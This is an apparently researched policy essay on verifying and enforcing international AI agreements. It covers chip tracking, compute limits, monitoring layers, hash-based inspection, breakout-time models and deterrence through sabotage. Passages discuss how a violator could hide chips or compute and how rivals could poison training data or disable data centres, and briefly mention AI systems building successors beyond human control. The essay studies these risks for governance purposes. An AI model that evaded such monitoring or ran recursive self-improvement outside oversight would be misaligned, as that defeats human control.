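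A reactor is large and cannot be moved, so destroying it can set a programme back to an early stage. Iran, however, had a stock of uranium that it could divide and hide, and trained engineers who would keep their knowledge even if its buildings were destroyed. An attacker can do little about the uranium or the engineers without knowing where they are.

The attackers also could not confine the harm from the wars of 2025 and 2026 to Iran. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, remained a battleground in December, after an April ceasefire and a June memorandum that soon broke down. A government that expects such harm may hesitate to strike, which lengthens its response time.

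A settlement would have to start with a new inventory of the uranium. In November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran would not send any of it abroad. Even if Iran readmitted the inspectors, some of the stock might be under rubble or impossible to recover, and Iran could blame any shortage on the bombing. If inspectors accounted for 90% of the stock, the missing tenth would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity.

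## 2023–2026: What could be detected under an AI agreement

IAEA inspectors in Iran could weigh uranium, but an AI model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy like any other file. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to make a model. Data and algorithms are as easy to copy as the model itself, so most verification proposals since 2023 have focused on the specialised chips that supply the computing power.

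Developers use these chips for training, which adjusts a model's numbers by running it on enormous amounts of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. Training a leading model can occupy thousands of chips for months, so other governments have a chance to notice the work before the model is finished.

### Counting chips

The first studies borrowed from arms control. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI development could be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. The preparation included developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up a partial inspection system that governments could complete later. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, by Wasil and colleagues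 (2024), compared ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres. Some, such as satellite photography, need nothing from the inspected country, while others need its permission or special features in its chips.

New chips are unusually easy to track because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. In the worst case, governments could halt production by closing a handful of plants. The consultants of 1946 had hoped uranium would be similarly easy to control, but prospectors kept finding more.

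Chips that companies already own are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has counted about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them, but its survey of large data centres located only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for. An inventory that missed just 1% would still miss about 200,000 chips. The stocks of bomb material that existed by 1950 created a similar problem for the Baruch Plan.

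Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably reveal data centres that use more than 10 megawatts (MW), enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In the public experiment behind this figure, a computer program found every larger site in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but even a site with tens of thousands of chips might escape notice if a government hid it.

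Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. They note that developers are getting better at spreading a single training run over several data centres, which makes the size of any one building less informative.

### Which training runs to declare

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay for War on the Rocks, describes a simple agreement the United States and China might reach. Each would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and undeclared runs above that amount would be forbidden. Both countries could keep developing AI, but each would have some warning of what the other was doing. A stricter agreement would ban the largest runs altogether.

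Negotiators would have to choose the amount, which is usually measured as the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a stated limit. The table shows how many chips a developer would need to reach each limit in 100 days, assuming that an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and needs about one kilowatt, including its share of the power for the building's equipment.

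| Training banned above | Number of proposals | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 1 | About 290 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 operations | 1 | About 2,900 | 3 MW |
| 10^27 operations | 2 | About 290,000 | 290 MW |

A ban at 10^27 operations would apply to huge installations that satellites can see. At 10^25, the data centre needed could be too small for satellites to detect reliably, so other governments would depend much more on chip records, inspectors and informers. The lower limit would cover more of the dangerous work, but it would be harder to verify and would bring many more data centres under inspection.

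### Looking inside a declared data centre

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The data centre records how it used its chips, and inspectors check those records. The data centre then shows that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

Like nuclear material accountancy, this method is weaker at large sites, where a small percentage left unaccounted for can be enough for a violation. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. If inspectors can account for 99% of those, the remaining 1% is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough for a run that two of the four proposals would ban. At a data centre with 10,000 chips, the same 1% would be a tenth as large.

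*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six layers of monitoring that could supply the evidence. It covers rules for uses of AI that involve thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Must other states trust the inspected state's chips? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A log of what each chip did | Yes | Some features exist, but not secure enough |
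| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | No, but both sides must trust the taps | Needs development |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the declared work adds up to the total | No, but checking the work needs computers both sides trust | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | No | Nearly ready |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in the official account | No | Nearly ready |
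| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | No | In use already |

Security features inside the chips could give the most precise evidence, but other states would have to be sure that the chips contain nothing else, which is very difficult to establish. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from an Oxford research programme, Harack, Trager and colleagues explain that nobody can check the complete structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. New security features would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

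Separate devices avoid much of this problem because they can be simpler and use older manufacturing methods. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two sides could build them together or test them thoroughly, then attach them to chips already in use.

Scher and Thiergart describe another option that requires no access to a developer's code. Inspectors could limit how fast data moves between small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Researchers are finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, so this limit, like the denaturing of uranium proposed in 1946, may protect less than it first appears to.

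If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, they can require the owner to switch the chips off and then check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort is to shut down the whole data centre. That is reliable, but the owner loses the use of all the chips in it.

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to get past all of them. If each layer had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, six independent layers would together have about an 88% chance. The three that depend on people may fail together, however, if only a few loyal staff know about the violation. Counting those three as one lowers the combined chance to about 76%. Network taps and power meters also record nothing at a site inspectors have never found. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden chips the hardest part of the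 problem, and they found that existing proposals focus more on monitoring known ones.

### How much of this exists

Inspectors could already visit data centres to count chips, install cameras and check that the chips have not been moved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections "currently deployable", though they need a lot of staff and do not provide continuous monitoring. It also cites work that found the most thorough AI audits, those designed to catch active deception, were not yet feasible.

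The technical methods are further from being ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority needed years of research, although they thought engineers could design and test one promising device in less than two years. Harack and colleagues thought some separate devices might take as little as several months of concentrated work. Baker and colleagues expected violators to be able to get around both the chip features and the separate devices until there was substantial progress.

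Harack and colleagues also estimated which kinds of agreement states could verify at once and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They found that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a shared purpose. Rules on what data centres compute were not yet verifiable but could become so within five years. They expected only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then, because the weapons are mobile and governments would be unwilling to expose them. These estimates allow for rapid technical change and for treaties that cover secret military uses, but they assume a political commitment that governments have not made.

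An inspector can check a declared computation by repeating it on another machine, but the results may differ slightly because chips round numbers in different ways. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce the rounding exactly. An inspector can then treat even a small difference as a real discrepancy rather than noise. The result applies to inference, and repeating a large training run would be much more expensive.

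Some simple measures need institutional authority that does not yet exist. Krawec (2026) examined 24 IAEA tools in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* and rated a confidential inventory of each data centre's hardware as having low feasibility for now, because no international body has the power to demand it. By contrast, researchers could build a public database of news, patents and company announcements without any government's permission.

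Export controls may provide a chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the United States could use video inspections and other checks to find out where exported chips have gone, and that a later agreement could use the same methods. The paper describes video inspections as relatively established and audits of cloud computing as novel. A company that buys American chips has a commercial reason to cooperate, but a rival government might not.

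### What would count as a danger signal

The consultants of 1946 wanted violations that anyone could recognise without knowing what the violator intended. An unregistered AI chip could be such a violation if the agreement required every advanced chip to be registered. An inspector who found one would have found a breach, whatever the chip was computing. At first, an unregistered chip would be a weak sign of deliberate cheating, because owners of older chips would make mistakes or file late, as many governments did with their chemical declarations. It would become a stronger sign as inspectors resolved these cases and manufacturers registered new chips at the factory.

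An undeclared data centre would be harder to interpret. A satellite can photograph the building and its cooling equipment, but not the chips inside. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, and cryptocurrency mines can have similar patterns of electricity use. A suspicious building would justify a visit, which inspectors would need to determine whether its use broke the agreement.

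If the chips are registered and the data centre is declared, inspectors still have to judge how the owner is using them. A limit on training compute makes this easier than a rule about purpose, since a run above the limit breaks the agreement even if the developer wants the model for medical research. But the limit will become a poorer guide to danger as developers learn to get more from the same compute. Daley adds that models can gain abilities without a new training run, by doing more computation when they answer a question. He regards training compute as a useful warning sign that negotiators will have to revise.

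Inspectors may also find a mismatch between a declaration and their own measurements without knowing what caused it. Cankaya lists cheating, faulty memory and mistakes in the checking software as possible explanations in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper. As a hypothetical example, if inspectors checked 10,000 pieces of work a day and one in 100,000 checks failed because of a fault, an honest state would have about 36 unexplained mismatches a year. Treating each one as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but routinely excusing them would give a violator a ready excuse. Cankaya wants the two sides to find out in advance what usually causes false alarms, and to agree on investigations that become more intrusive until they establish the cause.

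Someone also has to start the investigation, and states have been very reluctant to accuse one another. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre, therefore proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Faults would trigger inspections as well as cheating, so negotiators would have to decide how many unnecessary inspections to accept.

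### When better monitoring means better spying

A state may refuse to be monitored even by an accurate system. Coe and Vaynman point out that access which reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses, and Daley builds on this to argue that AI makes the problem worse.

To check a declared training run, a monitor might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data they exchange. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can assemble compute, where its shortages are and which sites work for its armed forces. A series of brief reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Better software for analysing the reports would expose more violations but also more secrets, including in data collected years earlier.

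Daley expects a government that fears this to provide less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the inspected government more afraid of spying. Improving the technology can therefore make an agreement less likely.

That outcome depends on what the technology improves. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, an inspected state could accept access that gave up to an 80% chance of detection, and a 33% chance was enough to deter cheating. If better analysis tripled what the same access revealed about other secrets without improving detection, the highest chance the state could accept would fall to about 27%, which is too low to deter cheating, so no deal would be possible. If the analysis also doubled the chance of detection, the state could accept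 up to about 53%, because inspectors would need less access. Daley's warning is persuasive where analysts learn about a rival's secrets faster than they learn about its violations. He gives no evidence that this is generally the case, and it would be hard to measure before the systems exist.

Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls "filterability". Monitors should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore other information would not be enough. Daley says it remains a conjecture that anyone could achieve this against a hostile government.

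### Can monitors learn only whether a state is complying?

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, an article for Lawfare, is more optimistic. He writes that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The designs he and others have in mind depend on the hash, a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. The hash changes if anyone alters the data, but it does not reveal what the data contain. Cankaya's system would use hashes as follows:

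1. Network taps calculate hashes of the data that the chips send and receive, and send only the hashes to the other side's inspectors.
2. The data centre's owner keeps the original data.
3. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random.
4. The owner loads the matching data into a sealed set of computers, which confirm that the data fit the hashes and repeat the work.
5. The inspectors receive an answer in a form that both sides agreed beforehand, such as whether the work was permitted.

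This meets a good part of Daley's requirement. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) adds a way for the owner to check the inspectors. A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, copies every message sent to the inspectors. The owner can calculate the hashes independently and check that the message contains nothing else. Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other.

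Inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of every record. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were. If one in ten thousand were false, inspectors would need about 32,000 checks for the same chance.

The network taps are still a design, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their version would monitor a data centre's external connections. This would make it harder for the owner to take the results of undeclared work out of the building, but it would not directly stop the work or help to find an undeclared data centre.

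Some information would also get past the filter. Cankaya's system needs continuous monitoring of who enters the building and which equipment they touch, and random inspections of the hardware. Inspectors would learn where the data centre is and roughly how large it is, even if they saw no code. A government that fears attack might worry about a register of these sites, as Iran may now worry about its nuclear declarations. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from other sensitive sites, which would limit what inspectors see but not hide the data centres.

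Another difficulty is that the sealed computers would have to handle the developer's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard, where neither can see the other's data. Under Cankaya's proposal, the confidential data would never leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. The inspectors would then have to trust equipment in their rival's building, so he wants both sides to run the checks on separate computers and compare the results.

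Cankaya also wants the taps to record enough detail to identify every piece of work, because he thinks compute totals would miss many of the violations that matter. Governments could then change the rules without replacing the equipment. But records detailed enough to check many different rules could also reveal information the owner never agreed to share. The more adaptable the system is, the more its security depends on the sealed computers releasing only the agreed results.

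Daley recommends that both countries test candidate systems before they settle their negotiating positions, and measure what each system reveals as well as what it detects. Scientists spent two decades on similar tests before their work went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

The tests would also have to measure detection time. Harack and colleagues note that states may want inspectors to wait before checking sensitive work, so that what they learn is out of date. A month's delay might protect a laboratory's current research, but in that month a developer could finish a forbidden model and copy it. Daley therefore wants checks during training, even though they would reveal more to a rival about work in progress.

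## 2025–2026: How much time a violator of an AI agreement would need

A country breaking an AI agreement would need chips, a data centre to put them in, and a training method. All three are improving quickly, so a breakout time calculated when governments sign the agreement would soon be out of date.

Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate, an inventory that missed 1% of it would miss 2.5 times as much computing power a year later. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* says that xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days. Developers also keep finding algorithms and training data that reach the same capability with fewer operations.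 This algorithmic progress, as researchers call it, is harder to control than chips or buildings because it consists mostly of knowledge.

### A leader, a follower and a secret advance

Gan models a pause between two countries. The leader is six months ahead of the follower when both stop trying to make their AI more capable. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader stays paused until it has detected the advance and restarted its own work, or until the pause ends as planned. It is still ahead when it restarts only if

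min(D + L, R) < T(d).

D is the detection delay, L is the implementation delay, and R is the time left in the pause. T(d) is the time the follower needs to catch up if it starts cheating d months into the pause. This adds a scheduled end date to the earlier timing condition.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. At the start, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. It closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. As a result, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

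The follower's own research speeds up because compute keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that waits a year before cheating faces the same gap but does research twice as fast.

Gan's full calculation also makes research faster as the follower's models improve. Without this small effect, the catch-up time is

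T(d) = ln[1 + (γ + δ) × G / (a × e^(γd))] / (γ + δ).

G is the capability gap (0.0585 on Gan's scale), a is the follower's own initial research speed (0.00162 a month), δ is the diffusion rate (0.106) and γ is the growth rate of research speed (0.0578). The simplified formula comes within 4% of Gan's figures.

| Months into the pause | Follower's own research speed | Catch-up time, Gan | Catch-up time, simplified formula |
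|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.0 months | 11.8 months |
| 12 | 2 | 8.61 months | 8.4 months |
| 24 | 4 | 5.74 months | 5.5 months |

### Why a fixed one-year standard fails

Suppose a treaty sets a 24-month pause and expects governments to detect and answer any violation within a year. That deadline roughly fits the start of the pause, when the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, the inspectors are still within the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month earlier.

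The end date protects the leader only if the follower starts late in the pause. A follower that starts in month 18 needs 7.1 months to catch up, but the pause ends after six, and the leader then restarts even if nobody has detected the violation.

A better standard would require faster detection as catch-up time falls. If restarting takes two months, the time allowed for detection shrinks from 10 months at the start of the pause to 6.6 months after one year and 3.7 months after two. Monitoring would therefore have to improve throughout the pause to give the same protection. Even with an instant restart, keeping a violator's chance of success to one in five would require the monthly chance of detection to rise from about 13% at the start to 24% after two years.

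Gan also asks how long both countries would agree to monitoring. In the model, monitoring costs more as the available time shrinks, and each country agrees to it only while the cost is lower than its gain from cooperating. With Gan's illustrative values, the cost is no longer lower once catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both would agree |
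|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

### How far to trust the dates

The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates for real countries. The conclusion that catch-up time shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates, as long as compute keeps growing.

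The assumed growth in compute may be too fast. Epoch AI's figure for new chips corresponds to a doubling every nine months. If the countries' stocks grew at that rate and everything else stayed the same, the simplified formula would give a catch-up time of 12.6 months at the start, 10.1 after one year and 7.8 after two.

Gan also assumes that the follower can secretly run its whole normal research programme, which would be hard to hide from inspectors who count chips and audit data centres. With one ninth of the compute, the follower's own research would be a third as fast, and catch-up would take about 18 months at the start, 14 months after one year and 10 months after two. Even these times may be too short, because diffusion in the model requires no compute, whereas a real project would need chips to use what it learned.

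Other changes make the problem worse. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months using only its own research. If the two countries start out equally capable, any secret advance puts the violator ahead at once.

However, being overtaken may not be decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it.

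The leader must also be willing to restart. In the scenario, there is an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower advance than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. Gan finds that the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, which leaves the agreement workable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Iklé's question about what follows detection is even harder to answer here, because restarting would endanger the leader too.

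### One ninth of the compute

Even a project that never gets more chips can gain from algorithmic progress. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above the amount of compute at which negotiators think dangerous capabilities begin, and a project has one ninth of that amount. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of g each year, the project can reach the same capability after

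ln 9 / ln g years.

If efficiency triples every year, a ninefold gain takes two years. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it takes about 15 months. A project whose efficiency tripled and whose compute grew 2.5-fold each year would need about 13 months.

The project might not have to wait two years before it starts training. If the full amount of compute would complete the run in 100 days, one ninth of it would take 900 days with the original algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a project that waits two years and then trains for 100 days would finish in about 27 months. If it instead started after 11 months, it would need to train for another 11 and would finish in 22.

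If the limit didn't change, this training run would be legal. Wohlstetter had made the same complaint about stocks of plutonium. To keep banning the same capability, governments would have to lower the limit to a ninth of its original level within two years.

The data centre needed would shrink as well. If a capability at first takes a 100-day run at a 290 MW site, a site below 10 MW could match it after about three years of threefold yearly progress, or about 18 months of tenfold yearly progress. Satellites cannot reliably find sites that small.

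### How fast algorithms improve

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of running models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model halves every two months. MIRI favours an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI.

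| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a project with one ninth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 24 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | 38 to 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2–50×) | 11 months (38 to 7) |
| MIRI | 60× | 6 months |

The published estimates that Epoch AI collected range even more widely, from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks quickly become too easy to show long-term trends, so many estimates rest on a line drawn through data from only a few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of this method could produce an apparent gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

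The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's figure describes how quickly later developers can match a capability that others have already reached. They do this partly through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. A secret project could use distillation to approach the level at which other countries had paused, but it would have no stronger model to learn from to go further. MIRI's rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast a violator could move beyond that level.

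Small projects may also gain less from new algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of model at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, so a small secret project might depend on discoveries made elsewhere. But the transformer experiments used no more than 10^18 operations, a million times fewer than the lowest training limit in the treaty proposals, and it is uncertain whether the pattern holds at that limit.

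Some governments might try to stop the discoveries themselves. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require restrictions on AI research. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them about their work. Few people can advance the field, so their disappearance into a secret programme might attract attention. But governments may refuse access to classified research, and tracking researchers will matter less if AI systems can do the research themselves. An illegal experiment would also leave inspectors much less to find than an unregistered chip would.

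### When an agreement should end

The compute limit gradually loses its meaning, so negotiators have to decide when to revise or end the agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a limit on training compute that the NATO countries and China accept while a few less advanced countries stay outside. He found that past treaties mainly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave, and do not include conditions for ending the whole agreement.

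Finke compares several possible conditions for relaxing or leaving the agreement. Accuracy here means how well a condition reflects whether AI development has become safe.

| Condition | Accuracy | Easy to verify? | Leaves states free to change course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
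| Creation of a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

A fixed end date is the simplest choice, but a developer that expected the agreement to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race. Critics of the Iran deal had similar worries about its expiry dates. A council of experts could instead judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might disagree with its verdict or reject its authority.

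Finke recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the compute limit. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Five years would give researchers time to work out what safe development requires, but it is a long time for a compute limit because a violator could catch up faster as compute grows. If compute kept doubling every six months, the simplified formula in Gan's model would put catch-up time at about 3.4 months after three years and less than two months after four. The comparison is loose because Finke's limit would allow some AI development.

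### Four months' notice

Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a case in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt site takes 12 months, but developers have completed a smaller leading site in about four months. He chooses the shorter period so that members can leave in time to stay ahead.

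Notice periods for withdrawal from past treaties ranged from three months, under New START and the Biological Weapons Convention, to two years, under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Finke's four months is shorter than most in a sample of 86 international agreements. He acknowledges that construction may become faster, and that monitoring chips could reveal an outsider's plans earlier. If no outside country could develop advanced AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

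Construction time is less useful for judging the danger from a member that withdraws. Such a country could already have large, inspected data centres that run existing models. When its notice period ended, it could start training on the same chips without building anything. The other members would have had four months to prepare, but so would the departing country. A longer notice period gives the other members more warning, but it also keeps them bound for longer if an outsider is about to overtake them.

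### Which capability would count as breakout

All these calculations need an end point, but AI has no agreed equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium. Gan's results depend heavily on which end point is chosen. Between two equally capable countries, an agreement could last until month 22.8 if a violator needed the equivalent of 18 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, and until month 12.4 if it needed 12 months. If six months of progress were enough, neither country would agree to the pause.

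Barnett would draw the line early enough to prevent any model that could itself cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop one that could, or be modified to do either. He points out that nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, or measure whether it could set off dangerous progress by itself. Existing benchmarks do not translate into a level of risk. Governments might learn only afterwards that a developer had crossed the line, so he advises them to act before the evidence is clear.

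Setting the line early makes a disaster less likely if governments can enforce it, but it also shortens the breakout time, because a violator has less work to do before reaching the line. If an existing model is already over the line, a violator needs only a copy. According to Barnett, the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no one has found a way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few, so inspectors would then have to find and monitor even very small groups of chips.

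## 2025–2026: How a violator of an AI agreement could be stopped

Detecting a secret AI project reduces the danger only if other states can then act against it. In Gan's model, the leading country responds by restarting its own work, which revives the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Two proposals from 2025 would stop the violator instead. One relies on threats of sabotage and needs no treaty, while the other is a draft treaty that allows military force as a last resort.

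### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a government that controlled superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate its rivals, and that one that lost control of it would endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore want to disable a project to build it before the project was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear powers, and think it already describes the present situation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats their argument as a forecast of what great powers will do.

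The threat works only if rivals can see a dangerous project, can disable it and will be believed. Hendrycks and colleagues think the project would be easy to see because it would need a huge data centre. They also think an intelligence agency could spy on most AI companies with one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone. They mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and build their own successors.

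A rival could use insiders or hackers to corrupt the project's training data or model, so that the finished system performs poorly. It could also shut down the cooling or a nearby power plant with open cyberattacks, or destroy the building with missiles, though Hendrycks and colleagues consider missiles probably unnecessary. They doubt that a government could protect itself by building underground, which would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction.

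To make the threat believable, governments would tell one another in advance how they would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.

### The objections to MAIM

Some critics doubt that governments would see enough of their rivals' AI work. Jason Ross Arnold warned that a sudden advance could surprise rivals who observe each other poorly. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues feared that bad intelligence could lead to a premature attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that any race to superintelligence has these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them by encouraging transparency.

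This is a fair answer to someone who prefers an unregulated race, but it does not show that a government could recognise a recursion in time. AI systems doing research can use the same chips and electricity as AI systems answering customers' questions. To tell them apart, a rival would probably need spies in the company or inspectors in the building. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes inspections, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability depends on each side having enough visibility into the other's AI development, as well as the ability to sabotage it.

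The red line is also disputed. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies the underlying assumption that rivals can detect some level of progress and interrupt it early enough to prevent superintelligence.

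Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months or years, and that better monitoring would let governments set earlier red lines. They add that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout. A recursion would be a poor danger signal by the standard of 1946, because it would probably grow out of AI systems that already help human researchers, and governments could disagree about whether it had begun.

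Rehman and colleagues also questioned whether the threat would deter anyone, because a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. Iklé had made the same objection to restorative measures. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat would be useful even against a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research and would reveal its intentions by doing so. Slowing the rival in this way would still achieve less than deterring it.

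Covert sabotage also fails as a warning if the developer mistakes it for a software fault. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives attackers cover. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage deters even if the victim cannot identify the attacker. This is plausible if the victim at least knows there was an attack, so an attacker who wants to send a warning has to give up some of its cover.

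*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence will depend on missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable.

Under MAIM, a single government can decide to attack on evidence from its own spies, without waiting for anyone's approval, but escalating in steps still takes time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recursion takes six months to produce superintelligence, and that a rival takes two months to discover it and another to confirm the evidence. If the rival then spends two months on covert sabotage that fails, it has one month left for cyberattacks or missiles. If the recursion takes only six weeks, it finishes before the rival discovers it. A government that expects so little warning has a reason to attack earlier, on weaker evidence, and to skip the milder steps.

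### The MIRI draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a treaty text with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They think superintelligence built with present methods could cause human extinction. Their treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, while letting people continue to use existing AI systems.

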